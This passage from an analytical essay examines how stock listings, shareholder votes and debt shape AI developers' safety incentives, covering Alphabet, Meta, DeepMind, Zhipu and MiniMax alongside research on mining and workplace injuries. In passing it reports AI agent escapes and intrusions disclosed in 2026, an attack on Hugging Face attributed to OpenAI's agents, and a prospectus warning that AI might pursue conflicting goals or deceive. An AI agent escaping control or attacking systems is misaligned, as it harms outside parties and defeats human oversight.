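Shareholders can put proposals on the ballot at annual meetings. Most are only requests, which the board can ignore even if they pass. Alphabet's ballot in June 2026 included proposals on AI-generated misinformation, the use of data in AI and the board's oversight of AI, according to Boardroom Alpha. All ten shareholder proposals failed.

Alphabet's official results understate outside shareholders' support for proposals that Page and Brin oppose. The two held about 7.47 billion of the 12.95 billion votes represented at the meeting, so a proposal they opposed would have received only 42% even if every other shareholder had supported it. Dividing the reported support by 0.42 therefore gives a rough estimate of support among the other shareholders.

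| Reported support at Alphabet | Estimated support without Page and Brin |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 31% | 73% |

The last row shows the actual result for a proposal to give every share one vote. Excluding all other Class B holders as well raises the estimate to 96%.

Shareholder proposals on AI have done less well. In 2024, about 18% of votes at Alphabet and 17% at Meta supported reports on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. That implies support from roughly two-fifths of outside votes at Alphabet and about half at Meta, where Zuckerberg's larger share of the votes lowers the overall percentage more. In 2025, every shareholder proposal at both companies failed, including one that asked Meta to report on the use of deepfakes in child exploitation.

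These votes are weak evidence that investors would accept a slowdown, because a report costs almost nothing to produce and misinformation is a more familiar problem than a model that escapes control. A vote on a proposal to delay frontier models until they passed an outside audit would be a much better test.

The White House accord calls for Google and Meta to have an independent committee review their safety controls. This may do more for board oversight than the shareholders did, though the founders will still decide who sits on the board.

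### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind, a London AI company, tried to protect safety decisions from its parent company, Google, by legal means. Google bought it in 2014 for about £400 million. As conditions of the sale, DeepMind's founders, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had asked for a ban on military use of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it. Google set up the board but never publicly named its members.

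DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff so in April 2021.

DeepMind had little bargaining power. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and Google waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Nearly all its income came from other parts of Alphabet, which also supplied its computing power. Google already owned all the shares, so it had no financial reason to give up control of technology it was paying for.

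Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their safety structures into their charters while they were still raising money, when investors had to accept the terms or invest elsewhere. DeepMind's founders asked for theirs mostly after the sale, when the new owner had no need to agree. Keeping a right is much easier than getting one from an owner in that position, but timing doesn't explain everything, since OpenAI's investors later obtained large changes.

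In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. This gave him far more influence over Google's products than he would have had running an independent DeepMind. But Alphabet's management can take that influence away whenever it chooses, while a trustee with a legal right to appoint directors is harder to remove.

The ban on military use did not last either. In February 2025 Google removed a public promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and another executive announced the new policy, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. An independent DeepMind might well have made the same change, because its safety structure would have relied on the judgement of the same people.

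### What investors hear about the danger

In their annual reports for 2024, Meta and Alphabet described AI mainly as a source of harmful content, lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. But in 2023, Hassabis and Legg, who lead AI work at Alphabet, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that the underlying risk was "pretty high", but that he was optimistic people would act together to prevent a catastrophe.

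Zuckerberg's public tone is closer to what Meta tells investors. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. But in September he said that building too slowly was a bigger risk than wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2025) quoted his prediction that the next few years could be "the most exciting period in our history". A year later, Meta (2026) quoted his promise of "personal superintelligence for everyone".

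The gap is therefore wider at Alphabet. The company could probably defeat a fraud claim because investors had already heard the podcast, but that does not explain why a risk the chief executive considers high gets so little attention in a document he signs.

Established companies also face fewer questions from the SEC when they raise money. Alphabet announced its share sale on 1 June 2026, priced the ordinary shares the next day and closed that part of the sale on 4 June. Large listed companies can sell shares under a registration statement that takes effect as soon as they file it, without SEC staff reviewing it first. Alphabet referred buyers to its existing annual and quarterly reports for a description of its business risks. Anthropic had to spend months answering the SEC's questions before it could sell shares to the public.

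## The Hong Kong listings of Zhipu and MiniMax

The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax went public months before SpaceX and Anthropic. Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax's the next day. Zhipu, which grew out of Beijing's Tsinghua University in 2019, makes the GLM models and sells mostly to companies and public bodies. Its registered name was Knowledge Atlas Technology, and it also goes by Z.ai. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, makes the video generator Hailuo and the companion app Talkie. Like their American rivals, both need outside money for computing, but they answer to a different regulator and work in a country where people expect AI companies to say less about catastrophic risks.

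### Listing without a profit

Hong Kong's exchange normally requires a company to have profits or substantial revenue. Since 2023, Chapter 18C of its listing rules has made an exception for "specialist technology companies", including AI developers. A company with at least HK$250 million ($32 million) of annual revenue can list if it is worth HK$4 billion or more. One with less revenue counts as "pre-commercial" and must be worth at least HK$8 billion.

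MiniMax narrowly missed the revenue threshold, with about HK$238 million in 2024, so its founder has to keep his shares for two years after the listing instead of one. The exchange also requires companies to spend a minimum share of their operating costs on research, from 15% to 50% depending on revenue, but sets no minimum for safety testing.

### Who bought the shares

Zhipu raised about HK$4.35 billion ($560 million), according to its lawyers, Linklaters (2026). Eleven cornerstone investors, who commit before the sale and agree to hold their shares for at least six months, took more than two-thirds of the offering. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to 640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that one was the insurer Taikang Life. MiniMax raised about HK$4.8 billion, according to Maples Group (2026), which advised on its listing. Cornerstone investors had committed $349 million, more than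 half of the total (Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* (2025)). They included Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state fund.

Zhipu planned to spend 70% of its IPO proceeds on research into general-purpose models, and 10% each on its cloud platform, partnerships and investments, and working capital (Knowledge Atlas Technology, 2025). MiniMax set aside about 90% of its proceeds for research and development (Liao, 2025).

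Neither company was about to run out of money. At the end of October 2025, Zhipu had RMB8.9 billion ($1.2 billion) in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, enough for just over two years at its recent rate of spending. MiniMax had almost $1.1 billion at the end of September, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*.

Zhipu had another reason to list. Its earlier investors held redemption rights, which let them make the company buy back their shares in certain circumstances. Zhipu had to record these rights as liabilities, and by June 2025 its total liabilities exceeded its assets by RMB6.2 billion. The listing ended the rights. In Chinese venture deals, redemption rights often take effect if a company fails to list by an agreed date, so staying private can also put a developer under financial pressure.

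### Revenue, losses and computing costs

The table gives both companies' results in millions of US dollars, with Zhipu's converted at 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

| | Revenue | Research and development | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2024 | 43 | 305 | 411 |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | 27 | 221 | 327 |
| MiniMax, 2024 | 31 | 189 | 465 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 180 | 512 |

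Roughly 70% of Zhipu's research spending in the first half of 2025 went to computing services. MiniMax attributed the growth in its costs mainly to the cloud services it rents for training. Its net losses also include increases in the recorded value of investors' preferred shares, which involve no cash payment.

Zhipu and MiniMax are much smaller than the American developers. Zhipu spent RMB3.18 billion on research in all of 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026). Anthropic spent about twelve times that amount on computing in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

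### Share prices and later share sales

Zhipu's shares rose 13% on their first day, to HK$131.50 (China Daily, 2026), and MiniMax's doubled. By 18 June Zhipu's shares traded at HK$2,094, eighteen times the offer price, and the company was valued at more than a thousand times its 2025 revenue. A shortage of tradable shares probably explains part of the rise. Zhipu had sold only about 8.5% of the company, and the cornerstone investors' purchases left less than 3% for everyone else to trade.

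Lock-ups on shares worth $11.5 billion began to expire in July (Chan, *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, 2026). The same week, Zhipu sold new shares at a 13% discount to the market price, but its shares still soared (Cao, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*, 2026). In September it raised another HK$39.3 billion, this time partly with convertible bonds (Caixin, *智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资*, 2026). The terms below come from two TMTPost articles, *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026) and *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026).

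| Month in 2026 | What Zhipu sold | Price per share | Amount raised (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 37.4 million shares | HK$116.20 | HK$4.35 |
| July | 19.8 million shares | HK$1,588 | HK$31.4 |
| September | 22.0 million shares | HK$714 | HK$15.7 |
| September | Convertible bonds due in 2027 | – | HK$23.6 |

The September price was 55% below July's, so the same money cost Zhipu more than twice as many shares.

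Zhipu raised about sixteen times as much after its listing as in the listing itself, enough to pay for research at the 2025 rate for about 19 years. On paper, it could therefore afford to delay a model for a very long time. But its investors expect fast growth, and unless holders of its interest-free bonds convert them into shares by 2027, Zhipu will owe them RMB20.1 billion, about a third of what it raised after listing.

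MiniMax has had a harder time. In July, while its share price was falling, it tried to raise HK$16 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds, mainly to fund AI infrastructure and model development (Hsiao, 2026, *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*). In August it asked shareholders to renew the board's authority to issue more shares (MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions*, 2026).

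### Plans to list on the mainland

Zhipu also plans to raise RMB15 billion on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). The China Securities Regulatory Commission must register the offering, and Zhipu then has 12 months to issue the shares (Stockopedia, 2026). MiniMax announced a mainland listing too. TMTPost's *大模型“双雄”回A记* reports that both companies' shares fell sharply after the announcements.

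Other Chinese AI companies have taken different routes. Kunlunxin, the chip unit of the search company Baidu, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January and began preparing for a mainland listing in May, according to Stockopedia. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, told staff at the end of 2025 that the company had more than RMB10 billion in cash and did not need to list soon.

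### Chip controls as a financing risk

Unlike American developers, who worry about paying for chips, Chinese developers may be unable to get them even if they have the money. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on its Entity List, which bars them from buying controlled American technology without a licence. Zhipu told investors that this had caused no material harm because it did not rely on such technology.

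That is only partly reassuring, because Zhipu depends on computing power rented from other companies. Its capital spending fell 83.8% in 2025 after it changed how it obtains computing power, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company*. MiniMax warned that export controls could stop its Chinese suppliers from getting hardware.

The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese AI, under a rule in force since January 2025. Zhipu excluded American investors from its listing, and MiniMax warned that the rule could limit what it raises from Americans. The rule exempts publicly traded shares, which gives Chinese developers a further reason to list.

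### Who controls the two companies

Zhipu has no shares with extra votes. Its founders and related companies agreed to vote together and held 33% before the listing. If they have neither bought nor sold shares since then, new shares have cut their stake to about 27%, below the 30% at which Hong Kong treats a shareholder as controlling. Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders have protected themselves against such dilution.

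MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, controls the company with shares that carry extra votes, which he holds through a group of companies and a trust (MiniMax). Hong Kong allows such shares up to ten votes each and cancels the extra votes if the holder dies, transfers the shares or leaves the board. Every share has one vote on some matters, including changes to the company's constitution and the election or removal of independent directors. Under these rules, Zuckerberg could not have approved Meta's new share class alone.

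Large technology companies own minority stakes in both developers. Before the listings, the delivery company Meituan owned 4.27% of Zhipu, and Alibaba owned 13.7% of MiniMax. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so MiniMax may face a milder version of Anthropic's difficulties with suppliers that are also shareholders and rivals. In Hong Kong, independent shareholders get a vote on a listed company's large dealings with any holder of 10% or more.

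City governments were among Zhipu's main backers. In 2025 investment companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai reportedly put in about RMB2.8 billion, roughly a third of what Zhipu had raised before listing. Each held only a small share, but the state also has power over Zhipu because public bodies are among its customers and regulators decide whether it can list in Shanghai. Local officials also have prestige at stake. *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), an article by the Beijing municipal government, presented the listing as proof that the city leads the global race in large models.

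Neither company has anything like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Hong Kong does require MiniMax to have a governance committee of independent directors, which checks that the company is run for the benefit of all its shareholders. The requirement protects investors from the founder, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for protecting the public from the company's models.

### What they told investors about danger

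MiniMax warned investors directly that advanced AI might pursue goals that conflict with society's interests, or develop unexpected abilities such as strategic planning and deception. It added that competition could make these dangers worse. It described the harm to itself as damaged reputation, closer regulation and lost trust, and did not say how likely any of this was.

MiniMax was more precise about legal and commercial problems. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in September 2025 over videos of their characters. The complaint lists about 500 films and programmes, and the maximum award is $150,000 for each, so MiniMax put the worst case at $75 million, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. It also disclosed that Apple had removed Talkie from its app store in some places for about two months, and that courts elsewhere were hearing claims that chatbots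 contributed to suicides.

Both companies discuss China's content rules, which prohibit, among many other things, material that authorities consider harmful to the nation's dignity. A company that breaks these rules can quickly have its service shut down, so they are an obvious risk to disclose.

Zhipu's prospectus summary lists twelve main risks, including competition, the supply of computing power and changing regulation. Another is that artificial general intelligence might not arrive, which would disappoint investors. None of the twelve is about a model that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon. The summary includes only the risks Zhipu considered most important, but Anthropic gave existential risk far more prominence.

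Zhipu had less reason to fear lawsuits over what it left out of its prospectus than it would have had in the United States. Directors can be liable for a misleading prospectus in Hong Kong, but the city has no American-style class actions, so investors depend more on the Securities and Futures Commission. In 2012 the commission won a court order that made the fabric maker Hontex offer to buy back about HK$1 billion of shares after a misleading listing.

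### Zhipu's promise in Seoul

In May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. MiniMax joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a framework defining the level at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025.

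Zhipu missed the deadline. In December 2025, the research group METR reviewed the twelve published safety frameworks it had found, none of which came from Zhipu or MiniMax. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, gave Zhipu an F in July 2025 and a D that December.

Zhipu publishes some safety results. Its 2025 technical report on GLM-4.5 includes scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, privacy and mental health. Such a test can show whether a model recognises harmful behaviour, but not whether it could carry out a cyberattack.

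The promise to stop would matter to shareholders if Zhipu intended to keep it, because the company might have to give up an important model. Zhipu's statements to investors suggest that it does not intend to. In its 2025 results, it credited rapid upgrades from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5 with giving it pricing power. Releases also matter more at Zhipu because they are hard to reverse. Anyone can download some of its models, and in the first half of 2025 it earned 85% of its revenue from models that run on customers' own equipment.

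### What the comparison isolates

Investors pushed all these companies towards growth, yet their warnings differ widely. Anthropic wrote at length about human extinction, while SpaceX, under the same American law, said much less about such dangers. MiniMax, which was subject to Hong Kong's rules, warned of misaligned goals. So neither shareholder pressure nor the place of listing can explain most of the difference. The beliefs of a company's leaders, and what its staff and customers expect to hear, probably matter more.

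The comparison has two weaknesses. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, so Zhipu and MiniMax may have had less danger to report. They also wrote their prospectuses in 2025, before the escapes and intrusions that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026. Their next annual reports will allow a fairer comparison, particularly if their own agents have had similar incidents.

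Zhipu and MiniMax differ more clearly from American developers in how they are regulated. In China a company must pass a security assessment before it offers a generative AI service to the public, so officials can already hold up a launch regardless of what shareholders want. The assessment mainly covers content. A national framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary. If the government added tests for those dangers to the compulsory assessment, Zhipu and MiniMax would face a check on releases that no American developer's shareholders, lenders or trustees now provide.

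## Whether listing and debt changed safety in other industries

No company that depends mainly on selling AI models has been listed for a year, and nobody can observe what Meta or Alphabet would have done as private companies. Better evidence comes from mines, factories and other businesses with longer records. Most studies count workplace injuries, which many American employers must log by law. They suggest that short-term profit targets and shortages of cash make companies somewhat more dangerous, but their findings on listing itself conflict.

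### Research after a listing

Comparing a company's research before and after its listing can mislead, because companies often list soon after a breakthrough and their research would probably have become less impressive even without the listing. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) instead compares American companies that completed an offering with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Bernstein's 2011 draft describes 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew, from filings between 1985 and 2003.

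The companies that withdrew their filings might still have been weaker than those that listed. To account for this, Bernstein used how the Nasdaq index moved in the two months after each filing. A falling market makes some companies withdraw, but it should otherwise have little effect on the quality of their research years later.

Suppose that 80% of companies list if the market rises after they file and 60% list if it falls, and that companies that file before a rise later produce patents with 8% fewer citations on average than those that file before a fall. The market changed the decision of only a fifth of the companies, so listing must have cut those companies' citations by about 40%.

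Bernstein's actual estimate was also 40%, measured over five years. The number of patents did not change, which suggests companies moved to more conventional projects. Andrews (2013), in a summary for Stanford's business school, reports that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that listed. The quality of patents from those who stayed fell by 48%. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from shareholders.

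In *Going Public*, Wies and Moorman (2015) similarly found that newly listed companies introduced more innovations but fewer breakthroughs. In later work described by Carrier Management (2022), they found that companies resisted this pressure better if they had set their priorities and built the necessary skills before listing. These companies also attracted more patient investors. If the same is true of safety, Anthropic was right to set up its trust and its safety policy years before it sold shares to the public.

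Bernstein's estimate applies only to companies that a falling market would have stopped from listing. Anthropic probably was not one of them, because demand for its shares was strong. OpenAI, which postponed its listing while its valuation was in doubt, is closer to that type.

Patents also don't directly measure safety. A listed developer that chose more conventional projects might approach dangerous capabilities more slowly, but might also give up on original ideas for controlling its models. The finding about departures is easier to apply to AI, because a developer that loses its best researchers may lose the people most likely to recognise a dangerous test result. Bernstein also found that companies that listed produced more spin-offs. In AI, departing staff can add to the competition, as former OpenAI employees did by founding Anthropic.

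### Injuries when a profit target is close

Investors compare a company's profits with analysts' forecasts, and even a narrow miss can sharply lower its share price. eBay's shares once fell 22% after it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined whether managers neglect safety to avoid such a miss. They used injury records from 2002 to 2011 (OHS Insider) covering 868 companies (MEC&F Expert Engineers, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, 2017).

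Caskey and Ozel found that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat their earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, a difference of roughly 12% (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Injuries rose where staff produced more or the company cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision.

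Bad management does not obviously explain the pattern, because companies that missed their forecasts also had fewer injuries. But an unusually busy year might raise a company's profits to the forecast and also cause more injuries, even if nobody decided to neglect safety.

The effect was weaker in highly unionised industries and in states where injuries cost employers more. It was also weaker at companies with many government contracts, because governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. A large customer can therefore make safety profitable. So far, though, the American government has used its buying power to punish Anthropic for restricting what its models may do.

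Analysts can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2022) found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts can both help and harm safety if outside attention generally makes managers more careful but a target just within reach tempts them to take risks.

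### Whether listed companies are more dangerous

The study closest to the problem of rare disasters is *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021), which followed 4,257 American coal mines and looked at what happened when a mine moved between private and listed owners. Inspectors classify each safety violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. Under listed owners, violations unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, while those most likely to cause one did not increase. Deaths rose by about four times the average rate. Miners also produced 13.2% more coal per hour, worth about $3.2 million a year in profit at an average mine.

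Gilje and Wittry report that all of this happened in years when coal prices were falling. Their explanation is that distant shareholders cannot tell bad luck from bad management, so managers try to look competent by taking risks that will probably not materialise. Violations also rose at listed companies' mines after the regulator's offices moved further away, but not at privately owned mines.

The study has weaknesses. Only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, and deaths are too rare to measure precisely. Companies also choose which mines to buy, so listed buyers may prefer mines that they can run harder. In the abstract of a 2022 revision, Gilje and Wittry no longer called the deterioration dramatic. Chen and Wittry (2025) give some further support in *Production and Externalities*, also a study of coal, where they found that more dispersed ownership led to 11% more production and 33%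 more safety violations. In their model, owners who cannot easily monitor managers tie the managers' pay to output instead.

*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite across a broader group of companies, with fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. The raw averages were 7.9 injuries per 100 employees at listed companies and 8.4 at private ones. Newspapers and regulators watch listed companies more closely, and when local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies. But companies that choose to list may differ from private ones in ways the comparison misses.

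I would give the coal study more weight when considering AI, because it separates unlikely dangers from everyday ones. Liang and colleagues mostly measured accidents common enough for a reporter or inspector to notice. A listed company could easily have fewer of those accidents and still have a higher chance of a rare disaster, such as an explosion.

### Debt and shortages of cash

Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to see. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched American listed companies' injury records from 2002 to 2009 with their accounts. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's debt relative to its assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries were not linked to later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing.

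Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis, and large swings in oil prices. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would cut injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Another factor could explain any one of these results, but to explain all of them it would have to coincide with all three events. A smaller 2003 study found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, though it did not account for permanent differences between companies.

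Cohn and Wardlaw cite some earlier research on risks to people outside the company. Airlines with lower profit margins had more serious accidents, and one study found some evidence that debt was also linked to accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Another study found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall products.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe after companies broke a loan covenant and creditors pressed them to cut costs. Lenders' demands for savings can lead companies to cut back on safety, even though lenders should in theory dislike risky bets.

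More cash does not remove the pressure to keep producing when demand is high. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that injuries in American metal mines rose when metal prices did, because stopping work then cost more. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without a rise in the value of the mines' output. Anthropic's listing gave it plenty of cash but did not reduce the sales it would lose by delaying a model while demand is growing quickly. OpenAI would also lose sales by delaying a model, and it has the added pressure of losing money.

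### What happened when companies left the stock market

When a private equity firm buys a listed company, the company no longer has to meet quarterly forecasts but usually takes on a lot of debt. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) matched 244 such buyouts between 1997 and 2007 to injury records from 13,452 workplaces. Injuries fell by 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces, starting in the second year. Inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so the new owners were probably not just hiding injuries.

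The fall was smaller after buyouts that used more debt, which fits the earlier findings. It was larger at companies that many analysts had followed or whose shareholders had traded often. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues linked the improvement to relief from short-term market pressure. In the later version, they called conclusions about short-termism speculative.

The researchers were right to be cautious about crediting the safety improvement to delisting, because a buyout changes much more than where a company's shares trade. Executives told them that the new owners refocused the business, collected more information and monitored every level of the company more closely. Better supervision could explain much of the improvement, and a listed company could adopt it too.

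### Founder control and its limits

Lichtenberg reported that technology companies with several classes of shares have outperformed similar stocks. The table adds average returns for other industries over up to three years. These figures come from *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026), which covers American listings from 1980 to 2024.

| | Several classes of shares | One class |
|---|---|---|
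| Technology, total return | 42.7% | 19.7% |
| Technology, compared with similar stocks | +18.6 points | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, total return | 22.9% | 17.0% |
| Other industries, compared with similar stocks | −12.1 points | −13.8 points |

Outside technology, companies with several classes of shares have almost no advantage over similar stocks. The technology average covers only 309 such companies, so a few great successes could account for much of it.

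The advantage also fades with age. An earlier version of *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) reports that companies with several classes of shares had a 14% higher market value relative to their assets than similar companies in the year they listed, but a lower one after seven to nine years. Cremers and colleagues warn that promising companies may find it easier to get such a structure.

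Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, found the same pattern. They also found that as companies with several share classes aged, their profit margins, productivity and innovation fell further behind those of other companies. These companies also became slower to cut investment when business was bad, which suggests that a fall in demand may not do much to restrain a founder's spending on AI.

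Two-thirds of the companies with several share classes had a rule that could end the extra votes, but most of these rules depended on insiders selling or transferring shares. Only 6.4% of companies set an end date. Anthropic's founders' share has no end date either, and the founders mostly decide when it lapses. If Anthropic followed the average pattern in Cremers and colleagues' data, the founders' control would start to cost investors money between 2033 and 2035.

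These studies measure value to shareholders, so a founder who gave up profits to keep the public safe would look like a failure in the data. The results therefore cannot show whether founder control prevents disasters.

### Public benefit corporations on the stock market

Nobody seems to have compared accident rates at listed public benefit corporations (PBCs) with those at ordinary companies. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became a PBC in 2021, more than seven years after it listed. About 99% of the votes cast supported the change, which cost shareholders almost nothing and so gave them little reason to object.

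The online marketplace Etsy had B Corp certification, a private certificate of social responsibility, when it listed in 2015. In 2017, after an activist investor complained about its costs, Etsy replaced its chief executive and dismissed staff. The certifier required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certification, and later that year Etsy gave up the certification instead.

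AppHarvest, which grew tomatoes in Kentucky, listed as a public benefit corporation in 2021 and went bankrupt in 2023. The news site Grist later reported workers' accounts of dangerous heat in its greenhouses. This is only one case, but it suggests that a public purpose may not protect even a company's own staff when money is short.

Giving up public benefit corporation (PBC) status has been easier since 2020, when Delaware stopped requiring a two-thirds shareholder vote. It now takes only board approval and a simple majority of shareholders, unless the company's charter requires more. xAI gave up its similar Nevada status while it was still private, so a company can abandon a stated purpose without having public shareholders.

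### Which findings apply to AI developers

Financial pressure is probably more dangerous for AI safety than for workplace safety, because AI catastrophes would be far rarer than workplace injuries. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. If the disaster would cost the company $100 billion, the precaution saves it $400 million a year on average, twice what it costs. But managers who skip it would report $200 million more profit a year and would have about a 97.5% chance of avoiding a disaster for five years. Bad management of workplace safety, by contrast, shows up in injury rates within a year or two.

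The victims would also mostly be outsiders, which further weakens the company's incentive to prevent a disaster. Workers can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, join a union or leave, so their employer bears some of the cost of injuring them. If the disaster in the example also did $1 trillion of damage that the company never had to pay for, the precaution would be worth another $4 billion a year to the public and nothing extra to shareholders. Research on pollution, which also hurts outsiders, gives some support to this. Shive and Forster (2020) found that independent private companies polluted less than listed ones, though companies owned by private equity did not.

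AI staff are a partial exception, because a global catastrophe would kill them too. Some already act a little like a union when they sign open letters or resign publicly, but their shares also give them a financial reason not to.

Precautions can also cost much more in AI. A factory can often prevent injuries with training or better equipment while still operating, but a developer may have to hold back its most valuable product. So a profit target that leads a factory manager to skip training could put much more pressure on a developer deciding whether to delay a model.

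However, listing should change founder-controlled AI developers less than it changed the average mining company. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders can largely ignore the share price, while most of the companies in these studies had no owner who could.

The effect of differences in measurement is harder to judge. Official injury records help reporters and regulators put pressure on listed companies. AI developers have no common way to count near misses, so outsiders have less data to monitor, although journalists follow these developers far more closely than they follow any mine.

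Requiring companies to include safety records in their financial reports could improve safety. An American law did this for listed mine owners. Safety improved and productivity fell, even though the regulator already published the records, according to a 2017 study by Christensen and colleagues that Gilje and Wittry cite. A similar rule for AI incidents might make investors pay attention to them, but it would also give developers a reason to define "incident" narrowly.

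If AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 12% increase, like the one in injuries near a profit target, would raise it to 11.2%, and a 57% increase, like the one in coal mines' low-probability violations, would raise it to 15.7%. Nobody can apply these percentages directly to AI, but even in the worse case most of the danger would exist without pressure from the stock market. Outside money has a larger indirect effect, because developers could not afford to build such powerful models without it.

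Companies become more careful after they see a disaster, but they can learn this way only if the early accidents are small enough to survive. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a mine disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80%, while productivity fell by 11%. The attack on Hugging Face may have had a similar effect on AI developers, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months after disclosing that its agents were responsible for the attack.
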